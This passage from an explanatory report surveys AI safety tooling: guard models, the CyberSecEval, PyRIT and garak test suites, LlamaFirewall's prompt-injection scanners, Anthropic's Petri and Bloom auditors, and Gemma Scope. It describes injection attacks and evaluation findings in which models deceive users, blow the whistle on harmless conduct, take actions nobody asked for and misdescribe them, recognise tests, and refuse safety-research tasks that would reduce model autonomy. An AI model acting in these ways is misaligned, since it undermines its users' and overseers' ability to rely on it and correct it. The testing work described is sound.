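| Auditability | Outsiders can test answers but not inspect the model | Outsiders can do both, and repeat the test later |
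| Withdrawal | The maker can end the service | The maker can't take back existing copies |
| Help to attackers | The maker can limit and monitor access | Anyone can study the model in private |

Privacy is the clearest advantage of downloadable weights. A hospital or school may not be allowed to send messages to another company, or may first need a contract and the consent of patients or parents. But a deployer who rents a server or pays someone else to run an open model still sends its messages to an outside company. The advantage is also smaller if the chatbot itself runs on OpenAI's servers, since OpenAI receives the messages anyway.

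A free hosted service is hard for a small company to beat on cost. At ten thousand messages a day, the homework company's own graphics processor would be idle most of the time. Running its own guard would make more sense if it had a rule that the hosted service didn't cover, or if its traffic reached the service's limits. Shieldstral needs only modest hardware, so more companies could realistically run it than could run a 120-billion-parameter model.

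A hosted moderation service can change without any work by its users. In 2024, OpenAI's endpoint added image checks and improved its coverage of languages other than English. Perspective's scores, however, shifted without warning. Downloaded weights stay fixed, which makes results repeatable, but a guard can become outdated, as Llama Guard 4 is doing. Deployers can detect either problem by regularly running the guard on a few hundred of their own labelled messages.

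Open weights allow outsiders to audit a model, but someone still has to do the audit and publish the results. OpenAI's documentation for its closed image classifier gives recall by race, age and sex. Its report on the open gpt-oss-safeguard models does not break down how well they label content in this way. The report includes tests of bias and of 14 languages, but OpenAI ran them with the models answering questions, so the results are of little use for judging moderation. Any deployer can test the open models on its own data, but outsiders largely have to trust OpenAI's figures for the image classifier.

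### Whether publishing a guard helps attackers

David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the Mila research institute in Montreal, objected to the release of gpt-oss-safeguard on security grounds. He told Nolan that open models of this kind "can help attackers as well as defenders" and would make it easier to find ways around similar safeguards. Companies that don't use the guard could also be affected, because attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. Deployers who are unaware of this risk could trust the guard too much.

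Two other researchers accepted the risk but thought the release was worthwhile. Mavroudis argued that sharing how defences work may cause some short-term pain but leads to stronger defences in the long run. He also pointed out that OpenAI has other safeguards for its own models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway. He said he and his colleagues had recently found, by accident, a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. An open guard would still help developers stop less determined people.

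Krueger is probably right that access to the weights makes an attacker's work easier, but nobody in the exchange had a measurement of how much easier. Trager's reply is convincing for a product like the homework chatbot, whose users are mostly curious or bored pupils who are unlikely to study a model's parameters. Without an open guard, the company might also have no filter to enforce its own rules. An attacker who downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard would not know the company's policy, but this offers little protection because repeated attempts would reveal much of it.

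The reply is much less convincing when a single successful attack does grave harm, because then the determined attacker is the one who matters. OpenAI's choices fit this distinction. It published a guard for general moderation, kept the more accurate Safety Reasoner internal, and restricted access to the image classifier.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a different objection. He said that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, one company's view of safety could become the norm and cut short wider discussion of what different sectors need. This criticism applies less to gpt-oss-safeguard, which lets deployers write their own policies, than to a hosted classifier with fixed categories. But OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply policies as experts OpenAI chose would, and a small company that adopts the teen-safety policies unchanged also adopts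 OpenAI's view of what teenagers should see.

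## Security test suites: CyberSecEval, PyRIT and garak

When a chatbot writes a working program with a security hole in it, a guard model will normally let the answer through because the text looks harmless. Developers can find such faults with test suites like CyberSecEval, which Meta released alongside Llama Guard. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak are frameworks for running tests on almost any chatbot.

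### One insecure-code test, from prompt to score

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, built their insecure-code tests from real open-source programs. They wrote a tool called the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for spotting 50 types of insecure practice in eight programming languages. It uses *static analysis*, meaning that it reads code without running it. A test for the language C works like this:

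1. The detector finds a line in an existing program that uses `strcpy`, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space set aside for it.
2. The team uses the ten lines before it as the prompt, and the model under test has to continue the code.
3. The detector scans what the model wrote. The model fails if the scan finds an insecure practice, such as another `strcpy`, and passes if it finds none.

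In a variant of the test, a language model first turns the original code into a request, such as "Write me code to parse a CSV file in C", and the model under test answers that request instead. In both versions, the score is the share of tests passed. A model that wrote gibberish would pass every time, so the team also measured how closely each answer resembled the original code.

To check the detector, the team labelled 50 answers per language by hand. It had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, so it misses about a fifth of the insecure code and the reported scores are somewhat too good. On average, the seven models in the 2023 study failed 30% of the tests. If the detector was equally accurate throughout, the true share of insecure answers was higher:

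$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = 30\% \times \frac{0.96}{0.79} \approx 36\%$$

Models better at coding tended to do worse on the tests. Code Llama 34B, the most capable coding model that Meta reported on, failed a quarter of them. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that a model that learns more from its training data also learns more of the bad coding practices in it.

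### From insecure code to patching

The first edition also tested whether models would help with cyberattacks, using 1,000 requests and a second language model to judge the answers. The models complied with 53% of the requests on average. Meta has added new tests in each edition since:

| Edition | Main additions | Result at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (December 2023) | Insecure code, help with attacks | 30% of code insecure, 53% of attack requests answered |
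| 2 (April 2024) | Injected instructions, misuse of code interpreters, exploiting small programs, false refusals | 26% to 41% of injections succeeded, depending on the model |
| 3 (July 2024) | Phishing, helping human hackers, hacking without human help | No significant help to human hackers |
| 4 (2025) | Patching, malware analysis, threat intelligence | No model close to a perfect score on the analysis tasks |

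*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) gave each model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and then a message meant to override the rule. It also introduced the *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A request to scan a network for open ports could come from an attacker or from the network's administrator, and a model that refused all such requests would look safe but be useless to security staff.

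The false refusal rate may be the edition's most lasting contribution. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, credits it with shaping later test sets. The review also notes that Meta published no figure for agreement between human raters, which makes the labels harder to trust.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) divides eight risks into risks to third parties and risks to application developers and users. In one study, novices and experts attempted hacking challenges with and without Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The model gave no statistically significant advantage over a search engine, but success rates varied so much that the study could have detected only a large effect. In a simulated ransomware attack, the model made little progress without human help.

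Wan and colleagues published the main weakness of each test next to its result. For example, the phishing victims were language models, which might not behave like people, and the programs in the exploitation test were very small. The results are now mainly of historical interest because they apply only to models from 2024, which the team ran with few additional tools.

In version 4 of CyberSecEval, Meta put more emphasis on defence. Its AutoPatchBench tests whether an AI agent can repair a program that crashes on certain inputs. The crashes are found by *fuzzing*, which means automatically feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs until it breaks. According to a comparison in *SeCodePLT* (2024), which presents a rival benchmark, AutoPatchBench has 136 cases and scores them by running the code. This is better evidence than a static scan because it shows directly whether the crash has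 stopped, but a good test must also check that the repaired program still does its job.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025), also part of version 4, tests models on the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. Models answer questions about malware and about reports on known attackers. Meta's documentation still described version 4 in May 2026, and there is no sign of a version 5.

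### How the suite has aged

The UK government's Inspect framework for testing AI models now has its own version of CyberSecEval. In April 2026, Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* reported results for five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models wrote insecure code in 33% to 49% of the tests, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The pooled rate was about 40%, compared with 30% for the much weaker models of 2023.

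This doesn't show that models have got worse. To save money, Inspect Evals ran only 45 of the 1,916 tests of each type, so where it measured a rate of 42%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 57%. The detector's accuracy may also have changed, since Bhatt and colleagues checked it on code from 2023 models, and a model that programs better might use a risky function safely. But the results give no reason to think that general progress in coding has solved the problem, and insecure code from models matters more as people rely on them to write more code.

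A full run would have cost an estimated $29 to $213 per model. That is little for an AI developer and affordable for most deployers, so more precise figures should be easy to get.

Other parts of the suite are in worse shape. Inspect Evals left out the patching tests because its version could not confirm that a patch worked, and the autonomous hacking tests because its version only simulated the target. Security researchers also have many newer tests to choose from. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive work, cites AutoPatchBench along with newer suites such as CyberGym-E2E, ZeroDayBench and ExploitBench. CyberSecEval's insecure-code tests and false refusal rate seem to have lasted best.

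### Meta's companion defences

Meta also released tools to reduce the risks that CyberSecEval measures. Code Shield came with Llama 3 and Prompt Guard with the third edition of the suite. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, combined newer versions of both with a third tool in one open-source package, which Meta uses in its own products. The package works as a set of separate scanners:

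- *Prompt Guard 2* is a small classifier that reads users' messages and outside text, such as web pages, and flags explicit attempts to override a model's instructions.
- *AlignmentCheck* uses a large language model to compare what an agent is doing with what the user asked for.
- *Code Shield* scans the code that a model writes for insecure practices.

An agent planning a holiday might open a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to a stranger. If Prompt Guard detects the instructions, the system discards the page. Otherwise, AlignmentCheck can still stop the agent when it switches from planning the trip to summarising private messages.

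On Meta's own English test, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2% at that rate, although its AUC was slightly higher (0.987 compared with 0.98). Meta got the improvement partly by narrowing the classifier's task. The first version was also meant to detect subtler attempts to redirect a model, which caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted.

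Even with the new version, if one text in a thousand contained an attack, only about 9% of the flags would be correct.

The team tested the scanners together on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 realistic tasks for agents:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

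Using both blocked about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks. Chennabasappa and colleagues consider that a modest loss. They also acknowledge that AlignmentCheck, which they call experimental, adds a lot of delay.

The main weakness of the result is that the team scanned recordings of earlier runs, which all used the same type of attack. A real attacker who knew about LlamaFirewall would try to get past it, which the attackers in those runs were not doing.

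Code Shield clears about 90% of code in under 70 milliseconds and sends the rest to a slower scan. Its reported precision and recall, 96% and 79%, are the same figures Bhatt and colleagues gave for the Insecure Code Detector in 2023, so the two tools probably share most of their rules. If they do, filtering a coding model's output through Code Shield would almost automatically improve the model's CyberSecEval score, because the filter would remove the code that the test would otherwise flag, but it would leave the insecure code that both tools miss.

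### PyRIT and garak

CyberSecEval comes with a fixed set of tests. A company that wants to test its own chatbot, with its own instructions and filters, needs software that can send it prompts, judge the answers and keep records. PyRIT and garak both do this, with different names for the parts:

| Part | PyRIT (Microsoft) | garak (NVIDIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Datasets, plus converters that vary the wording | Probes, each for one type of weakness |
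| System under test | Target | Generator |
| Scorer | Mostly other language models | Detectors: keyword searches, look-ups and classifiers |
| Report | A database of conversations and scores | A full log, a list of failures and a web page of results |

Garak is closer to a finished product. The user names a model or the address of a chatbot, and garak runs every probe it has unless told otherwise. One probe checks whether a coding assistant recommends software packages that don't exist. The matching detector looks up each recommended package in the official index and records a failure if it isn't there. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the software normally collects ten answers to each prompt because a model's answers can vary. It marks the result as a failure if any answer is bad, and gives the failure rate.

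PyRIT requires more work from its users. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, counts more than 53 datasets and 70 converters in PyRIT but calls it a set of building blocks that users have to assemble into a pipeline. PyRIT can run long conversations in which one model adapts its messages to the target's replies, and it has a graphical interface for manual testing. Rubinlake, a consultancy, warns in its assessment *PyRIT* that because language models do the scoring, results vary between runs and include false positives that someone has to review. It also notes that version 1.0, released in July 2026, can't read results stored by earlier versions until users convert them.

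Microsoft's red team built PyRIT for its own work. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the tool let the team move from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. Garak began in 2023 as the project of Leon Derczynski, then a professor in Copenhagen, and moved to NVIDIA's public code repository in November 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Garak (software)*. NVIDIA's contribution has therefore mainly been to maintain and expand garak.

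People outside both companies use the tools. The same encyclopedia article cites recommendations of garak from Microsoft, Cisco and the security company Trend Micro, and a 2024 Fujitsu review that called it the leading scanner of its kind. NVIDIA claims on the garak website that many companies have built successful products on it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a hands-on evaluation of PyRIT, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). AppSec Santa, a guide to security software, counted 117 contributors to PyRIT and 71 to garak in 2026. Outsiders have clearly put real work into both tools, but none of this shows how many deployers run either one regularly.

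Microsoft also uses PyRIT commercially. In April 2025 it built the tool into its Azure AI Foundry platform, as Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes, and in November it extended the service to AI agents. Like IBM's guard, the free version is useful without the paid one, because PyRIT has the permissive MIT licence and can test other companies' models.

### What testing adds to a guard

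Unlike a guard, a test suite can reveal faults in the main model. The model's developer can then retrain it, or a deployer can choose a different model. The homework company could also run garak on its complete chatbot, with the guard switched on and then off, to see how much the guard helps. Testing adds no delay to live conversations, and a false alarm wastes a tester's time instead of blocking a pupil's question.

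These tools mostly test whether a model resists misuse and writes safe code. They don't test whether it would deceive its developers or pursue its own goals, which is closer to what Anthropic's Petri is for. This security testing is useful, and its results can guide training, but it is a small part of checking whether a model is aligned.

Like open guards, published tests can help attackers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledges that PyRIT can do harm as well as good. The case for releasing such tests is fairly strong, since most of garak's probes implement methods that researchers had already published, and small deployers would otherwise have to collect and adapt those methods one by one.

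### Leaked tests and missed faults

Once a test is public, it can end up in a model's training data. Bhatt and colleagues warned of this in 2023 and recorded which code repository each test came from, so that developers could leave those repositories out of training. Doing so is voluntary, and outsiders generally can't check whether a developer has done it.

Leaked test material can lower a model's score as well as raise it. A model that had memorised the original program in an insecure-code test would tend to reproduce the insecure line and fail. Memorising published answers, such as those to the questions in *CyberSOCEval*, would make a model look better than it is. Meta reduced the problem in the second edition's exploitation tests by using software to generate new programs at random.

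Developers can also train a model to score well on a test without copying its prompts. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak* that benchmarks lose value faster in security than elsewhere, because attackers keep inventing new methods while defenders work on scoring well against the known ones. A model that has learned to refuse the published prompts may still fail on new ones. Garak can use another model to write new prompts in response to the target's answers. This helps, but the version NVIDIA describes is a prototype that looks only for toxic language.

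A test can only find the faults it covers, even if nobody has trained for it. Meta left some injection methods out of CyberSecEval 2, reasoning that a complete list would soon be out of date. Scorers also miss faults. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a keyword detector recognises only one known problem, so a model that failed in an unexpected way could pass.

Suppose a chatbot passes all 840 attempts on one garak probe. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.36%. The real uncertainty is greater because each prompt produces ten answers, so the attempts aren't fully independent. An attacker also doesn't pick prompts at random from garak's list, and can keep trying until something works. NVIDIA itself still has people search for new kinds of failure by hand, and uses what they find when it decides whether to release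 a model.

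## Anthropic's Petri and Bloom: released tools for auditing model behaviour

PyRIT and garak mostly test whether an outsider can make a chatbot misbehave. Petri, which Anthropic released on 6 October 2025, tests for misuse too, but also for faults in the model's own conduct, such as deceiving its user, resisting shutdown or *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). Bloom, released that December, measures how often a model shows one such behaviour. Checking a model for these faults is part of alignment research, so both tools count directly against the view that what companies give away is not alignment work.

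### One scenario, from instruction to score

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains that looking for such faults by hand means building a simulated setting, running the model in it and reading long transcripts. Petri uses two other language models to do most of that work. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a scenario in a few plain sentences. An *auditor* model acts it out with the model under test (the *target*), and a *judge* model then scores the transcript.

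In one scenario, a fictional company dumped clean water into the ocean. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model would blow the whistle when there was no wrongdoing. In tests of this kind, the target model worked as an autonomous agent inside the company, with a routine task such as summarising documents for a meeting. The documents made clear that the water was safe, but they came with messages about keeping the matter "under wraps" because the "optics might look bad".

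The auditor makes up everything the target sees. It writes the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), defines tools such as a file reader and an email program, and writes the result each time the target uses one. If the target emailed a regulator about the water, the auditor would return a fake confirmation without sending an email. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach, for example after a refusal.

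The judge first picks out quotations from the transcript, then uses them to write a summary and score the target from 1 to 10 on a list of behaviours. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details when it had to collect quotations first. In the whistleblowing tests, only a score of 9 or 10 counted.

Some models tried to report the clean water, though less often than they reported real wrongdoing. Anthropic takes this as support for its idea that the models were partly playing a role, because a secret memo in a story usually leads to a whistleblower. The models may also have doubted the memo, as a human employee might. In either case, a company would not want an agent that reports it to the authorities for harmless conduct.

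Anthropic also varied other details of these scenarios. Models were much more likely to blow the whistle when they worked autonomously than when they had a user to report to, and less likely when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved. Adding a dramatic line such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" measurably affected only two models, both from Anthropic.

### The launch study

For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and scored 36 behaviours. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each served as both auditor and judge, to limit the effect of any one model's bias. Each of the 14 models therefore went through 555 conversations, and each conversation received five sets of scores.

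Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, then the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly tied for the best results. Both rarely helped with misuse, and their misuse scores were about half those of earlier Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Kimi K2's results are harder to interpret because it often failed to call its tools correctly.

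The scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a model deceives people. Each score is an average over all the scenarios, many of which give the target model no particular reason to show the behaviour being scored. Anthropic also described the seed instructions as rough starting points and the study as a pilot, not a definitive benchmark.

Researchers can also use Petri for controlled experiments. Anthropic used it to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write before answering. The auditor asked a true-or-false logic question, altered the target's written reasoning so that it pointed to the opposite answer, then rewound the conversation and had the target answer again from the altered text. Models ignored the altered reasoning more often on easy questions, which suggests that they hadn't needed written reasoning to answer them. Anthropic had taken more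 than an afternoon to build this experiment from scratch, but recreated it in Petri in about 15 minutes.

### How Bloom measures one behaviour

Petri is meant for finding unexpected faults across many scenarios. With Bloom, a researcher starts from a description of a single behaviour, and the software generates many scenarios to measure it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages, here applied to "delusional sycophancy", meaning that a model encourages a user's false beliefs:

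1. *Understanding*: a model reads the description and any example transcripts, and works out what counts as the behaviour.
2. *Ideation*: it writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, such as a user who believes they can talk to their pet by telepathy.
3. *Rollout*: it plays the user in each scenario, along with any tools, while the target responds.
4. *Judgment*: a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and a second judge reports on the whole set.

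The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models: delusional sycophancy, self-preservation, bias towards a model's own work, and sabotage over a long task. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model. In the sabotage test, the system prompt told the target to carry out a hidden harmful goal, so the test measured whether a model could and would follow such an order, not whether it would sabotage anything on its own initiative.

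To check that Bloom measures what it should, the team secretly instructed a model to behave oddly, in ten different ways, and compared it with the ordinary version. Bloom clearly distinguished the two versions on nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which was just as common in the ordinary model.

The rankings depend partly on the settings. When the team changed how much the evaluating model reasoned, the rankings of four Claude models for self-bias had an agreement score of only 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased almost every time, but the order of the other three changed considerably. Bloom also writes its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so an elicitation rate does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A model with a rate of 20% might show the behaviour to very few real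 users.

### Who maintains the tools and who uses them

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and new results. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribing them when questioned.

In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version links to Bloom, so one set of software can do the jobs of both tools. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the project as a collaboration with the Red Team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. By May 2026, Petri had more than 170 scenarios and 38 scored behaviours.

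UK AISI is also the best-documented outside user. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built on Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant at an AI company and was given tasks it could quietly do badly. The team found no confirmed sabotage.

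They did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or change its values. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests when a team member asked it to format text describing the study's scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. A developer that wants AI systems to help with safety research would need to know about these refusals, which a test for sabotage alone would have missed.

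Other researchers use Petri to check whether a change to a model has worked. For one 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers wrote a separate Petri scenario and scoring guide for each fault they were trying to fix.

No rival laboratory appears to have published results from running Petri on its own models. OpenAI came close in 2025, when Anthropic used Petri's forerunners to compare the two companies' models in a joint exercise. Google DeepMind has built a similar tool, Gram, for testing Gemini agents.

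### Judge errors

In the sabotage study, the judge flagged a small share of conversations, and all the flagged ones that Souly and colleagues reviewed were false alarms. The target usually had a reasonable justification for doing less than its best. Guard models have the same problem with false alarms when the harms they screen for are rare.

Judges can also be inconsistent or biased. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice in preliminary experiments for the launch study, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, although its scores for other companies' models mostly agreed with theirs. Anthropic also warned against using o4-mini alone, because it tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and scored worrying transcripts too low.

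Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed fairly well with human scores, with a correlation of 0.86 on 40 transcripts. However, Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped it. Petri's default judge scores all the behaviours at once. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that a judge matched human labels better when it scored one behaviour at a time. They checked this on 65 transcripts, and only for signs that the target knew it was being tested.

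Anthropic recommends that people read the transcripts, using the scores to decide where to start. This works well for catching false alarms, as UK AISI's review showed. It finds faults that the judge missed only if reviewers also read a sample of low-scoring conversations, which uses up some of the time Petri saves.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and Petri's early scenarios contained many clues that they were tests. Some messages carried dates from 2024, before the end of the target model's training data. When posing as a human user, the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users do.

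For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a classifier that sends unrealistic auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. But some models then took fewer unrequested actions, probably because they missed opportunities to misbehave that were now less obvious.

Souly and colleagues made their tests more realistic by imitating the software in which Anthropic's coding agent runs. On everyday coding tasks, even the best model could tell the resulting transcripts from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot because their stakes were unusually high, which is hard to avoid when testing behaviour in high-stakes situations.

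Newer models are better at telling Petri transcripts from real conversations. In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed each model one of each and asked which seemed more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript half the time. They also tried a more compute-intensive method, in which the auditor drafts four versions of each message, revises each one twice using criticism from a copy of the target model, and sends the version the copy judges most realistic.

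| Model under test | Standard Petri transcript wins | With revised messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs the target inside the real software a coding agent would use. On coding scenarios, it raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but the improvement was not statistically significant for three of the five models tested.

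These figures probably overstate the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about it during one. Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted probably understates the problem. In UK AISI's study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. GPT-5 never did, but UK AISI couldn't read its full reasoning.

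The more realistic audits also found more worrying behaviour in Sonnet 4.6 but less in GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful steps buried in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning, whereas in ordinary Petri audits the harm was obvious and it refused. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, in contrived situations that the realistic audits no longer produced. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind's finding with Gram that measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the settings were more realistic and the models got fewer nudges to misbehave. An unrealistic audit can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a deployer can't assume that the true result is always worse.

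### Who decides what to test for

Petri's default settings reflect Anthropic's judgements about good conduct. Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current models, since they often see only part of a situation and may misunderstand it. That position is reasonable, but others could disagree. When Souly and colleagues asked Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 to help make a model less inclined to blow the whistle, they sometimes refused on the ground that models should be able to report wrongdoing when appropriate.

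Anthropic has also used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it may gradually train them to do well on its own scenarios. A Claude model tied with an OpenAI model for first place in both of Anthropic's published comparisons. Given those ties and the use of some judges from other companies, the results don't show bias, but they are a good reason for outsiders to write their own scenarios.

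Users can edit Petri's default scenarios and scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept only 101 of the 173 built-in scenarios and 8 of the 38 scored behaviours, dropping those that had little to do with misalignment, such as how funny the model was. Editing the defaults takes some expertise, though, and a company that runs Petri unchanged will mostly test for the behaviours that worried Anthropic.

Anthropic says it gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. Meridian, an outside organisation, now controls future changes, but the tool still depends partly on Anthropic's support. Anthropic supplied most of the computing power for Ahlqvist and colleagues' study and employs one of the study's two senior researchers. Ahlqvist and colleagues still reported openly how easily models recognise Petri's audits.

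This concern applies less to Inspect, the UK AISI framework on which Anthropic built Petri. Inspect connects to different companies' models, runs a test and records the results. The same software can run an alignment audit or the fixed coding tests of CyberSecEval, and whoever writes the test decides what counts as a fault. UK AISI also has no model of its own to sell, although it relies on developers for early access and for a view of their models' reasoning. But a researcher using Inspect alone would still have to write the scenarios, simulated tools and scoring guide, which is the work Petri was designed to save.

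## Released interpretability tools: Gemma Scope and circuit tracing

Petri records what a model does in a staged situation. Interpretability tools let researchers examine the internal activity behind that behaviour. In principle, this could expose a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Google DeepMind released a set of these tools, Gemma Scope, in 2024 and a larger set in 2025. Anthropic released a library in 2025 for tracing how a model reaches an answer.

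### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token in a text. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the list has roughly 3,500 entries. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one entry can respond to several unrelated subjects. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives a common explanation, called *superposition*: the model has more concepts to represent than the list has entries, so it stores each concept as a direction (a particular mixture of many entries), and the directions overlap.

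A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that researchers train to separate these mixtures. It has a dictionary of directions, called *features*, with far more features than the list has entries, and it rewrites the list as a sum of just a few of them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the two steps as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

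$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's list of numbers. The first equation, the encoder, calculates a strength for each feature, and $\sigma$ sets any strength below that feature's threshold to zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of the original list. Training adjusts the thresholds, the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

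$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the number of active features multiplied by $\lambda$, a penalty the researchers choose.

Suppose a model's list has only two entries, (3.1, 3.9), and the autoencoder has four features. The constants are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, which keeps the arithmetic short.

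| Feature | Direction | Strength before threshold | Threshold | Final strength |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (1, 0) | 3.10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3.90 | 5 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 | 1 | 4.98 |
| D | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.14 | 1 | 0 |

Only C is active. The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), which is close to the original. Lowering D's threshold to 0.1 would activate D too and make the result exact. The penalty determines which is better:

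| Active features | Squared error | Total when λ = 0.1 | Total when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 0.0196 | 0.1196 | 0.0296 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.0200 |

Training favours using C alone when the penalty is higher and using both when it is lower. Lowering the penalty therefore makes descriptions more accurate but longer, with more features for people to interpret. DeepMind released several versions of each autoencoder so that researchers could choose the balance they wanted.

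Training doesn't give features meanings, so researchers or a language model label each one based on the texts that activate it. A label such as "online scams" may be only partly right. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model may actually use, and note that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure an autoencoder's quality.

### What Gemma Scope contains and what it cost

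| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Partial coverage | Three layers of Gemma 2 27B | – |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | All five sizes |
| Features per autoencoder | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Model activity stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
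| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

(M stands for millions of parameters.)

The first release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different penalties. DeepMind trained them at three places in each layer: the attention part, which moves information between tokens; the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately; and the running total that the layer passes on. The autoencoders have more than 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap.

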